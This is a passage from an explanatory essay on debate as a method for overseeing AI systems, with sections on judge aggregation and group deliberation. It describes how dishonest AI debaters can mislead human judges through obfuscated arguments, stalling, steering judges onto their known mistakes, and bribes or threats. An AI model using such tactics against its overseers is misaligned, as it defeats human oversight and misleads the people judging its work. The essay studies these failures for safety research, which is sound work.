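One of their examples is a claim that is true only if several conditions all hold. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all six of its cables are sound, and the judge gives each cable an even chance of being sound. In fact all six are. Each debater has four arguments. Alice, who says the bridge is safe, reveals four sound cables, which raises the judge's belief that it is safe from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4. Bob, who says it is unsafe, spends his four arguments on the colour of the paint and says nothing false. Bob's answer of 0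 is 0.25 away from the judge's final belief and Alice's answer of 1 is 0.75 away, so her score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and she loses. With six arguments each, Alice would have revealed all six cables and won.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix, neither of which affects the judge's belief until someone mentions it. Once Bob, the dishonest debater, raises the problem, Alice has to use an argument to point out the fix. If Alice has four arguments and Bob can raise four such problems, she uses all of hers on replies and never presents her own case. In a harsher version, each objection takes several arguments to answer.

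In Kovařík and Carey's third difficult case, the judge is confident but keeps changing her mind. A lamp is on if an odd number of its five switches are up, and the judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being up. She begins 95% sure that the lamp is off. When a debater reveals that one switch is up, she becomes 96% sure that it is on. When she learns that a second is up, she becomes 97% sure that it is off. If all five switches are up and the debate ends before she has seen them all, the last speaker can choose the verdict. As a practical test, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of the speakers. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

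Debates behave better when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently, like answers from different people to a survey. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence on each side. If one unit of strength doubles the odds, then

final log-odds = initial log-odds + evidence for − evidence against,

with logarithms to base 2. Each side's best strategy is simply to show its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. But a short debate can still mislead. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the case for "yes" has two pieces of evidence with strengths of 3 and 1, and the case for "no" has six pieces with a strength of 1 each.

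| Arguments per side | Evidence shown for yes | Evidence shown for no | Judge's belief in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 20% |

The last row gives the correct answer because it includes all the evidence. A judge who stopped after two arguments per side would have been fairly sure of the wrong answer. The error depends on how unequal the unseen evidence is. If both sides present their arguments from strongest to weakest, the judge can at least tell when more debate won't change the outcome. For example, if a side's last argument had a strength of 1 and it has two arguments left, it can move her by at most 2 more units.

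The model also covers a judge who can take in only a little at a time. Each argument then gives her one more binary digit of a feature, in the way that one might learn a person's city before learning the street. If each feature in the list matters at most half as much as the one before it, the judge can get close to the truth without learning everything. Let L be the most that the correct answer can vary. The paper's bound on the error after N arguments per side is

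L / 2^√N,

with √N rounded down. With 100 arguments per side, this is about a thousandth of L. The result depends on knowing that the unseen details are unimportant, which was not the case for the last two cables of the bridge.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect. Its debaters can reveal only isolated facts, while real debaters can make broad claims that they then have to defend. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to debate's success. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, liars did much worse when they had to commit to one digit.

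### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, mainly about physics, with human judges. The dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided awkward questions, the researchers made them state separate claims and continued the debate on one of those claims. When debaters used ambiguous words, the researchers let the opponent cross-examine an earlier copy of the speaker.

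Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring, because rewarding debaters for wins encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest estimate looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. They instead scored the probabilities with a rule of the kind that Michael and colleagues later used for their judges. With base-2 logarithms, the honest debater averages −0.14, which is higher than the dishonest debater's −0.27.

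None of these repairs solved the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like one an honest person would make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process many times. By the end it has almost certainly relied on a false claim, but it doesn't know which one, so questioning it won't reveal the mistake.

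Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it could answer questions like this reliably, it could factor the number. The honest debater can offer a proof that the test works, but the dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the proof must be wrong and that it doesn't know which.

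Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. In their physics debates, however, they saw no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were long too, and two that they mapped out had already reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written down. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to side with the honest debater.

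A judge can learn very little by checking only some of an argument's steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fatal flaw. The judge picks 50 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. That would happen every time with a sound argument and 95% of the time with a flawed one, so her confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 51%.

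Experts often know things for reasons they can't put into steps a layperson could check. A physicist may trust an intuition because it has worked in hundreds of similar cases. In a debate she would have to replace it with a long explicit argument, and it might not help her find a flaw in an opponent's argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AI, where a computation that is short in a model's own terms can be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Cross-examination of a complete chain of reasoning avoids obfuscation, but the model has to write that chain out.

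Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust a long argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw, either because the argument isn't too large or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. They are less sure how much arguments with hard-to-find flaws matter in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of easier tricks.

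### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the critic an easier job. In the original form of debate, Bob has to find the false step in Alice's argument. In their version, he is an "estimator" who only says how likely each step is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that grows with his agreement.
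2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high or that it is too low, or she declines to bet. She then breaks her claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how their truth or falsity goes together.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the larger claim, and this settles the bet. If Alice got the direction right, she wins an amount that on average equals the gap between his earlier estimate and the new one. If she got it wrong, she loses that amount.
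5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 for that claim.
6. At the last level, Alice bets on Bob's last estimate, and human judgement settles the bet in place of new probabilities from him.

Alice might give an obfuscated argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is false, where nobody can tell which. Bob says that each step has a 10% chance of being false and that exactly one of them is. His estimates are consistent, because together they imply that Alice's conclusion is false. Alice then has to choose a step on which he is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is, so she can't exploit his uncertainty.

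The same uncertainty could defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all ten steps are true and the conclusion needs every one. A dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one is false and give each step a 10% chance of being the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so Alice wins very little by exposing him. Because the rules provide no way to distinguish this case from the previous one, her argument is rejected.

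An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. When ten steps all have to be right, ρ is 10. For the claim with 66 supporting papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. To deny that claim outright, Bob has to be wrong by at least a quarter about some of the papers, and Alice can win a useful amount by challenging him there. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so what she wins when she finally exposes him outweighs anything she lost earlier.

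An argument that isn't stable loses whether it is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since the estimator can still win on average against false claims. But a correct model may have no way to win. One bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, for example, so they suggest having software check mathematical claims and leaving debate for less exact ones. That would not cover every case, since the tenant in the lease dispute was right because of a single amendment that no number of other clauses could have replaced.

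The theorem also doesn't provide a usable method. It shows that for any fixed Alice there is a Bob who can hold his own with only moderately more computing power, but the procedure in the proof needs access to the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find such a Bob in some other way. The bound on his computing power also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

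The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues removes some of these limits, but it needs the same kind of stability. They think people should be very suspicious of any argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and would fail if one of those judgements were wrong. A sceptic can agree and still object that some true conclusions are supported only by fragile arguments.

### How one wrong belief spreads

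So far the judge has been able to recognise a false step when shown it. In judge hacking, the debater leads her to a question that she gets wrong, which requires neither a hidden flaw nor a shortage of time.

For example, in the prime-counting debate, Alice correctly says that there are 31 primes between 1 and 128. The judge knows which numbers are prime, except that she mistakenly believes 91 is prime, when it is 7 × 13. Bob, who is dishonest, disputes whichever half of the range contains 91.

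| Range in dispute | Alice's correct count | Count the judge would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 31 | 32 |
| 65–128 | 13 | 14 |
| 65–96 | 6 | 7 |
| 81–96 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–96 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–92 | 1 | 2 |
| 91–92 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

At the end, Alice says that 91 isn't prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins. The judge was right about 127 of the 128 numbers, but her one mistake made every count that included 91 wrong. A dishonest Alice could use the same mistake by claiming 32 primes and defending 91 as the extra one. An honest Bob would find the false count at every level but still lose, because the judge believes 91 is prime.

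In a real debate, somebody could show the judge that 7 × 13 is 91. It is harder to correct her when no short demonstration can refute her false belief, or when she has learned to distrust the kind of evidence that would. Kovařík and Carey add that debaters may find something like a software bug in a human judge, or may try bribes and threats, which don't have to be real as long as she believes them.

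Voudouris, Witte and colleagues (2026) examined this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a judge must do well on the worst claims a debater can lead her to, not just on average. The judge of the prime numbers was more than 99% accurate on average, but the debate was always about her one mistake. The paper also suggests that a varied group of judges might help, although adding judges who share a bias would not remove it.

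Stability slows the spread of errors but doesn't stop it. Suppose an argument has three levels with ρ equal to 4 at each, and every claim at the bottom has at most a 1% chance of being misjudged. The chance of error can grow to 4% one level up, 16% at the next and 64% at the top. This is the worst case, where the mistakes fall where they do most damage, but a dishonest debater is looking for those places. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at the top, the judge could misjudge no more than about one bottom claim in 6,400.

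### Allowing for the judge's mistakes in advance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among their open problems. One proposed remedy is to allow for the judge's errors in the rules of the debate. It assumes that she is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers he changes.

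This makes her look for arguments that don't depend on any small set of judgements. If she has 66 supporting papers out of 99 and Bob overturns five, she still has 61, but if she is counting primes, he only has to overturn one number. To stop him from marking too much, the rules use a copy of Bob saved at the start of the debate. The copy predicts whether Bob would mark each question, and a random sample of questions shows how often it predicts that he would.

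The remedy depends on what "a fraction of all questions" means. Suppose people would normally ask a judge a million different questions and she would get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Trained debaters may keep bringing her those same 10,000 questions, so that she is wrong almost every time. One can look up which questions trained debaters ask, but that doesn't show how many of them the judge gets wrong.

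ε is hard to measure because nobody has the correct answers to compare with, which is also why people want debate. A team of experts with plenty of time could check a sample, though they might share the judge's mistakes. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly. That would find the most cautious setting that still works, which might not be cautious enough.

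The rule can also reject good arguments about narrow subjects. If Bob chooses what to mark as unreliable after hearing the question, he can use his allowance on the few facts that decide it. The amendment to the lease is a tiny part of everything the judge might have to assess, so Bob could mark it and the tenant would lose. Finally, the basic result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could guard only against sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

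### A wrong verdict with good reasons

Sceptics object that a debate gives the judge reasons for her verdict even when the verdict is wrong. A judge who answers directly may be able to say only that her answer seemed right, but after a debate she can always cite the winning side's arguments. A debater defending a false answer has the same incentive as its opponent to produce quotations, reasoning steps and replies, and its arguments go into the same record.

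Obfuscated arguments are the clearest case. As Barnes and Christiano describe it, the judge sees the same thing whether or not the long argument is honest. One debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and the steps that anyone checks are almost always correct. A reviewer who reads the record afterwards sees the same thing and has no better grounds for objecting.

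Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, observe that language models can write fluent, plausible legal analysis that misapplies the rules and reaches the wrong answer, and that non-specialists may find such analysis persuasive. In their experiment on contract questions, adding a judge model to a pair of advocates improved accuracy in all three setups where one model played every part. So a judge can sometimes avoid being misled by fluent advocates. But they only compared debates with and without a judge, so their results don't show whether the judge would have done better without the advocates.

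A good justification is weak evidence that a verdict is right if wrong verdicts often have one too. Suppose 70% of a judge's verdicts are right, and a reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones as well supported. An approved verdict then has a 71% chance of being right, up from 70%. If the reviewer approved only half of the wrong verdicts, the chance would be 82%. In its strict form, the sceptics' claim is that the two approval rates are equal, in which case approval would carry no information about whether a verdict is right.

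That is too strong as a general rule. A transcript also contains the losing side's objections, so a reviewer can check whether the judge ignored a good one. It is also easier to audit than a guess given without reasons. If model A had overlooked the amendment and the tenant had lost, a lawyer with the full lease could have read the reasons, searched for anything that contradicted them and found the mistake. But she would have relied on the full lease, which the judge lacked. A reviewer who has only the transcript of the prime-counting debate and also believes that 91 is prime will uphold the verdict for Bob.

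## The case for independent jurors, and what pooling information can add

The case for having judges vote independently is that if they make different mistakes, those who are right about a question can outvote those who are wrong. A second judge can't correct the first if both believe that 91 is prime. Judges who deliberate before the final verdict can share what each has noticed, but one judge's mistake can also spread to the others.

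### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group of n jurors chooses between two verdicts by majority vote, and one verdict is correct. Each juror has the same probability p of voting for it, and p is greater than ½. Whether one juror is right is independent of whether the others are. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

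M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. The theorem says that M rises with the size of the jury and approaches 1.

Suppose seven jurors have separate evidence and each is right 71% of the time. Exactly four of them are right in 21.7% of cases, five in 31.9%, six in 26.0% and all seven in 9.1%. The majority is therefore right 88.7% of the time.

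If jurors are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes their majority even less accurate. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 39% of the time. Adding weaker jurors can also lower accuracy. If two jurors who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best juror deciding alone.

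Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that anything affecting them all, such as the same witness, the same concepts or a noisy room, can still make them err together. In the earlier example, seven judges like Ruth, who has a 60% chance of being right on any question, reach 71% if they err independently. A panel of judges who all share Sam's blind spots is right only 70% of the time, whether it has seven members or seven thousand.

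Copying similarly makes the majority less accurate. The encyclopedia describes a model in which one juror is an opinion leader and each of the others copies the leader's vote with some probability. If the six other jurors in the 71% example copy the leader half the time and otherwise decide for themselves, the majority is right about 74% of the time. This removes most of the benefit of having seven jurors, even though each is still right 71% of the time.

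### What a shared transcript changes

Judges of the same debate read the same transcript. Dietrich and List (2004) examine how shared evidence affects Condorcet's theorem in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the truth gives rise to a body of evidence, and the jurors are independent only in how they interpret it. Even an ideal reader can go wrong if, for instance, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

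Let r be the probability that the transcript points to the truth, meaning that an ideal reader of it would give the correct verdict. Let c be the probability that a juror reads it as the ideal reader would. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that exactly k of n jurors are right is

r × C(n, k) × cᵏ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − r) × C(n, k) × cⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − c)ᵏ.

The first term covers transcripts that point to the truth, and the second covers misleading ones, where a juror is right only by misreading. Adding up the cases in which most jurors are right gives

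panel accuracy = r × M(n, c) + (1 − r) × (1 − M(n, c)).

Suppose the transcript points to the truth in 85% of cases and each juror follows it 80% of the time. A single juror is right 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of the time, as before. A majority of seven jurors follows the transcript 96.7% of the time but is right only 82.7% of the time, because it also follows the transcript when the transcript is misleading.

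| Jurors | Right, with separate evidence | Right, with one shared transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| 7 | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 95.9% | 84.7% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 85.0% |

A panel that shares a transcript cannot exceed 85% accuracy, however many jurors it has. Five jurors with separate evidence already reach that accuracy. For seven jurors with a shared transcript to match seven with separate evidence, the transcript would have to point to the truth in about 91% of cases. Sharing a transcript reduces accuracy much less in a panel of three, and small panels matter because oversight has to be cheap. Carro and colleagues, for example, used panels of three or four judges.

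Transcripts also differ in how hard they are to read. If p(e) is the probability that a juror is right after reading transcript e, the general formula for errors that are correlated in this way is

panel accuracy = Σ P(e) × M(n, p(e)),

summed over all possible transcripts, where P(e) is the probability of each. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on transcripts that a juror reads correctly more than half the time, and 0% on those that a juror reads correctly less than half the time. A large panel therefore magnifies whatever a typical juror tends to conclude from each transcript. Condorcet's theorem survives only if no transcript misleads most jurors.

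In the simple version, one can also work out how strongly two jurors' errors go together. With p as each juror's overall accuracy, the correlation is

ρ = r × (1 − r) × (2c − 1)² / (p × (1 − p)),

which is 0.22 in the example. That may look small, but it makes the variance of the number of correct votes 1 + 6ρ, or about 2.3, times as large as it would be for seven independent jurors.

A shared transcript also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. When the seven jurors see separate evidence, they agree on the correct verdict 9% of the time and almost never agree on the wrong one, so a unanimous verdict is right 99.8% of the time. When they share a transcript, they are unanimous 21% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is right only 85% of the time, which is hardly more reliable than one careful reading of the transcript.

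Dietrich and List also allow for deliberation by counting everything the jurors say to one another as evidence. The limit then depends on how often the transcript and the discussion together point to the truth. Discussion could raise the limit by adding something the transcript lacks.

### A hidden profile

Separate votes sometimes fail because each person has only part of the evidence. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one fact for A. The other six are divided among them.

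| Member | Facts known for A | Facts known for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A |

In a secret vote, B wins three to none. If A and B were equally likely at the start and each fact doubles the odds in favour of its side, each member gives A a 33% chance. With all the facts, they would give it an 89% chance. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. More voters wouldn't help if they had the same kind of partial information, because each of them would prefer B too.

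Discussion can solve the problem in principle, but Stasser and Titus expected it to fail often. A fact is more likely to come up if three people know it than if only one does, because any of the three can mention it. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. In the example, each member could learn four new facts in favour of A and needs to hear at least two to change sides. If each new fact has a 30% chance of coming up, she hears 1.2 on average. If that chance falls to 20% because members prefer B and mention fewer facts for A, she hears 0.8.

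Stasser and Titus tested this with students in groups of four, who chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Together, the four members still had the complete profiles. A textbook published by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that groups with full information chose A 83% of the time. Groups with divided information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Tests of what members remembered showed that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted views of the candidates.

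Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone already knew, but only discussion of unshared facts improved their decisions.

Appointing advocates is one way to bring out more information. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. In another experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups without one, but had more personal conflict. The improvement in decisions may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

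These results support debate more than deliberation among its judges. In the lease dispute, the debaters hold the unshared facts, and the contest gives each a reason to reveal those that help its side. Judges who have all read the resulting transcript share most of their evidence. By deliberating, they can mainly pool details that some of them missed, or what individual judges know about leases.

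### Voting strategically

Condorcet assumed that jurors vote for the verdict they believe is right. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this may be irrational even when every juror wants the correct verdict. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied or one short of what the rule requires. A strategic juror therefore asks what the others must have seen for her vote to matter.

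Suppose three judges decide by majority vote whether to reject a proposed solution, and half of all solutions are flawed. Each judge notices a flaw in 60% of flawed solutions and imagines one in 10% of sound ones. On her own evidence, a judge who sees no flaw should think the solution has a 69% chance of being sound. But if the others vote honestly, her vote decides the outcome only when one of them sees a flaw and the other doesn't. That happens with 48% of flawed solutions and 18% of sound ones. Given such a split and her own evidence, the solution has a 54% chance of being flawed, so she should vote to reject it even though she saw nothing wrong.

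If all three reasoned this way, they would reject everything and their votes would carry no information. If they first share what they saw, they can reject any solution in which at least one of them found a flaw. They are then right 83% of the time, compared with 81% if each votes honestly and the majority decides. In practice they might gain more, because a judge who has found a real flaw can usually show it to the others.

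Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) argues that the problem is worse when conviction requires a unanimous vote. In an example with the same seven jurors, each right 71% of the time, half of all defendants are guilty and jurors favour conviction whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. A juror's vote can change the result only if the other six all vote to convict. If those six vote according to their own evidence, the defendant is 98.9% likely to be guilty even when her evidence suggests innocence, so she should ignore it. But if every juror always ignored her own evidence, the six votes would carry no information about guilt. In equilibrium, a juror whose evidence suggests innocence votes to convict about 70% of the time.

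| With unanimity required to convict | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each juror votes on her own evidence | 9.1% | 0.02% | 54.5% |
| Jurors vote strategically, without talking | 52.7% | 18.6% | 67.1% |
| Jurors share their evidence honestly, then vote | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |

Strategic voting makes this jury more accurate than honest voting under the same rule, but still less accurate than a single juror. Enlarging the jury doesn't help, because the share of innocent defendants it convicts rises towards 22%. Under simple majority rule, these jurors would have no reason to vote strategically. A juror's vote would change the verdict only when the others split three to three. An even split gives her no evidence about guilt, so she can simply follow her own.

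The last row of the table shows the effect of letting jurors share information before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) adds a straw poll before the vote. If the jurors want nearly the same standard of proof, each can report her evidence honestly, and all of them then vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. If their standards differ enough, a juror who would convict on weaker evidence than the others has a reason to claim that her own evidence points to guilt even when it does not.

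Gerardi and Yariv (2007) showed in *Deliberative Voting* that once jurors can talk, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This is because all the jurors can vote the same way after talking, and then no single juror can change the result by voting differently. Bad outcomes can be equilibria for the same reason. If everyone expects everyone else to vote guilty whatever the evidence, nobody gains by voting to acquit.

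Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, summarise this research as showing that people may have reason to manipulate both the discussion and the vote, even when they all want the correct result. The organiser of a panel of judges for AI debates can avoid much of this. Under a scoring rule like the one Michael and colleagues used, each judge is rewarded according to her own reported probability and gains nothing by thinking about the other votes. The organiser can then choose how to combine the reports.

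### Two experiments with human crowds

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's answers but not their reasons. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students each. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' estimates on two of the questions, saw the group's average on two, and saw everyone's estimates on the other two.

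When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. These students also became more confident than students who saw no one else's estimates. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider relying on that range would have been more likely to go wrong.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how people can agree more without the group learning anything:

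error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity.

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the group's error is 100, which equals the average individual error of 1,500 minus the diversity of 1,400. If each person then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. The average individual error falls to 450, but diversity also falls, to 350, so the group's error is still 100.

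The Zurich result depends partly on how one measures the group's answer. The average first guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184, because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large guesses. It gave 132. The Zurich result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), who wrote *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, because earlier research had found that showing people either statistics or arguments from the previous round made them more accurate.

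*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on group discussion, run from the stage at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires with 5,180 participants. They first answered eight general knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. One question was about the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, while a sixth person wrote the answers down. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

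The main analysis used the 280 five-person groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The benefit appeared only when the researchers combined several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first answers, and two groups did no better than ten individuals.

A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. On the questions that people didn't discuss, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups' answers also beat those produced by seven simple rules they might have followed, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached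 agreement.

After talking, people in the same group gave more similar answers, as in Zurich, but the different groups moved further apart. Averaging across groups could then cancel some of their errors, and the researchers did better still when they took revised answers from different groups rather than several from the same one. People in Buenos Aires exchanged reasons within small groups that remained independent of one another, whereas the 12 people in Zurich exchanged only numbers and all saw the same information.

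The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, though neither closely resembles judging a debate. Both used numerical estimates, where a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low, and nobody in either was paid to mislead the others. The Buenos Aires analysis also left out many groups with incomplete answers. It still gives good evidence that a minute of talk can improve accuracy more than hundreds of extra opinions, at least when the groups stay separate.

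### When argument is worth the lost independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann identify three ways a vote can waste the evidence voters have. A fact that many voters know is counted many times. A vote based on strong evidence counts no more than one based on weak evidence. And some facts matter only in combination. One judge may know that a landlord waived all late payments made before June, and another may know that the tenant's late payment was made in May, but neither fact settles the case alone.

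Discussion is good at fixing the last two problems, but it can make the first worse. In their model, each piece of evidence is a number that is positive if it supports one verdict and negative if it supports the other. It varies around the truth with a standard deviation of σ. A judge adds up the numbers she has and votes accordingly. Someone who had all s pieces of evidence would be right with probability

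Φ(√s / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose σ is 2 and nine judges each have one separate piece of evidence. Each judge is right 69% of the time, and their majority is right 89% of the time. If they pooled all their evidence, they would be right 93% of the time. If instead only one judge shares her evidence and the others correctly add it to their own, each of the others is right 76% of the time, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Her evidence affects all nine votes, so when it is misleading, often too few of the others have evidence strong enough to outweigh it. Measuring only individual accuracy would make the discussion look helpful, even though it made the majority less accurate.

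In simulations, Dietrich and Spiekermann found that discussion could do harm in four situations: when people begin with entirely separate evidence, when they share little but readily accept what they hear, when some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and when some evidence is much easier to take in. They regard the first as artificial and think real groups usually gain from talking, provided everyone contributes and no kind of evidence has an advantage. Debate can easily give some evidence an advantage, because a skilled debater will choose the points a judge finds easiest to accept, which may not be the strongest.

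The shared-transcript formula gives a rough condition for when hearing the same argument is worth it. Suppose judges who hear nothing have separate evidence and are each right with probability p, while judges who hear the debate rely only on the transcript. The debate makes the panel more accurate if

r > (M(n, p) + M(n, c) − 1) / (2 × M(n, c) − 1).

For seven judges who each follow the transcript 80% of the time, the condition is as follows.

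| Each judge alone, no debate | Panel of seven, no debate | How often the transcript must point to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | more than 50.0% |
| 60% | 71.0% | more than 72.5% |
| 71% | 88.7% | more than 91.4% |
| 80% | 96.7% | impossible to improve |

In the lease dispute, judges who haven't read the document can only guess, so they lose nothing by all relying on the same debate, and even a mediocre one would help. If they were seven property lawyers who had each studied the lease separately, the debate would have to be right more often than their combined vote to help. That requirement is too strict for judges who add the transcript to what they already know. It is also too strict for judges whose separate opinions share a bias, because it assumes their errors are independent and so overstates how accurate the panel would be without the debate.

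Judges can also keep some independence by reading different debates on the same question. Suppose seven judges each read a different transcript, and each transcript independently has an 85% chance of pointing to the truth. Each judge is still right 71% of the time, but the panel is right 88.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% when all seven read the same debate. Real debates between the same two models would probably share some flaws, so the gain would be smaller, and it would require seven debates instead of one.

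## Does argument help beyond supplying missing facts?

The judge in the lease dispute needed only a few clauses from a document she hadn't read. She might have decided just as well if someone had given her those clauses without any argument. To test whether argument helps beyond supplying missing facts, experimenters can show some judges the evidence alone and others the evidence with the arguments, or they can use questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

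### Extracts with and without arguments

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions mainly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People who only skim a story often get the hard questions wrong.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the story for each question. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and the extracts on others, and the story, extracts and arguments on the rest.

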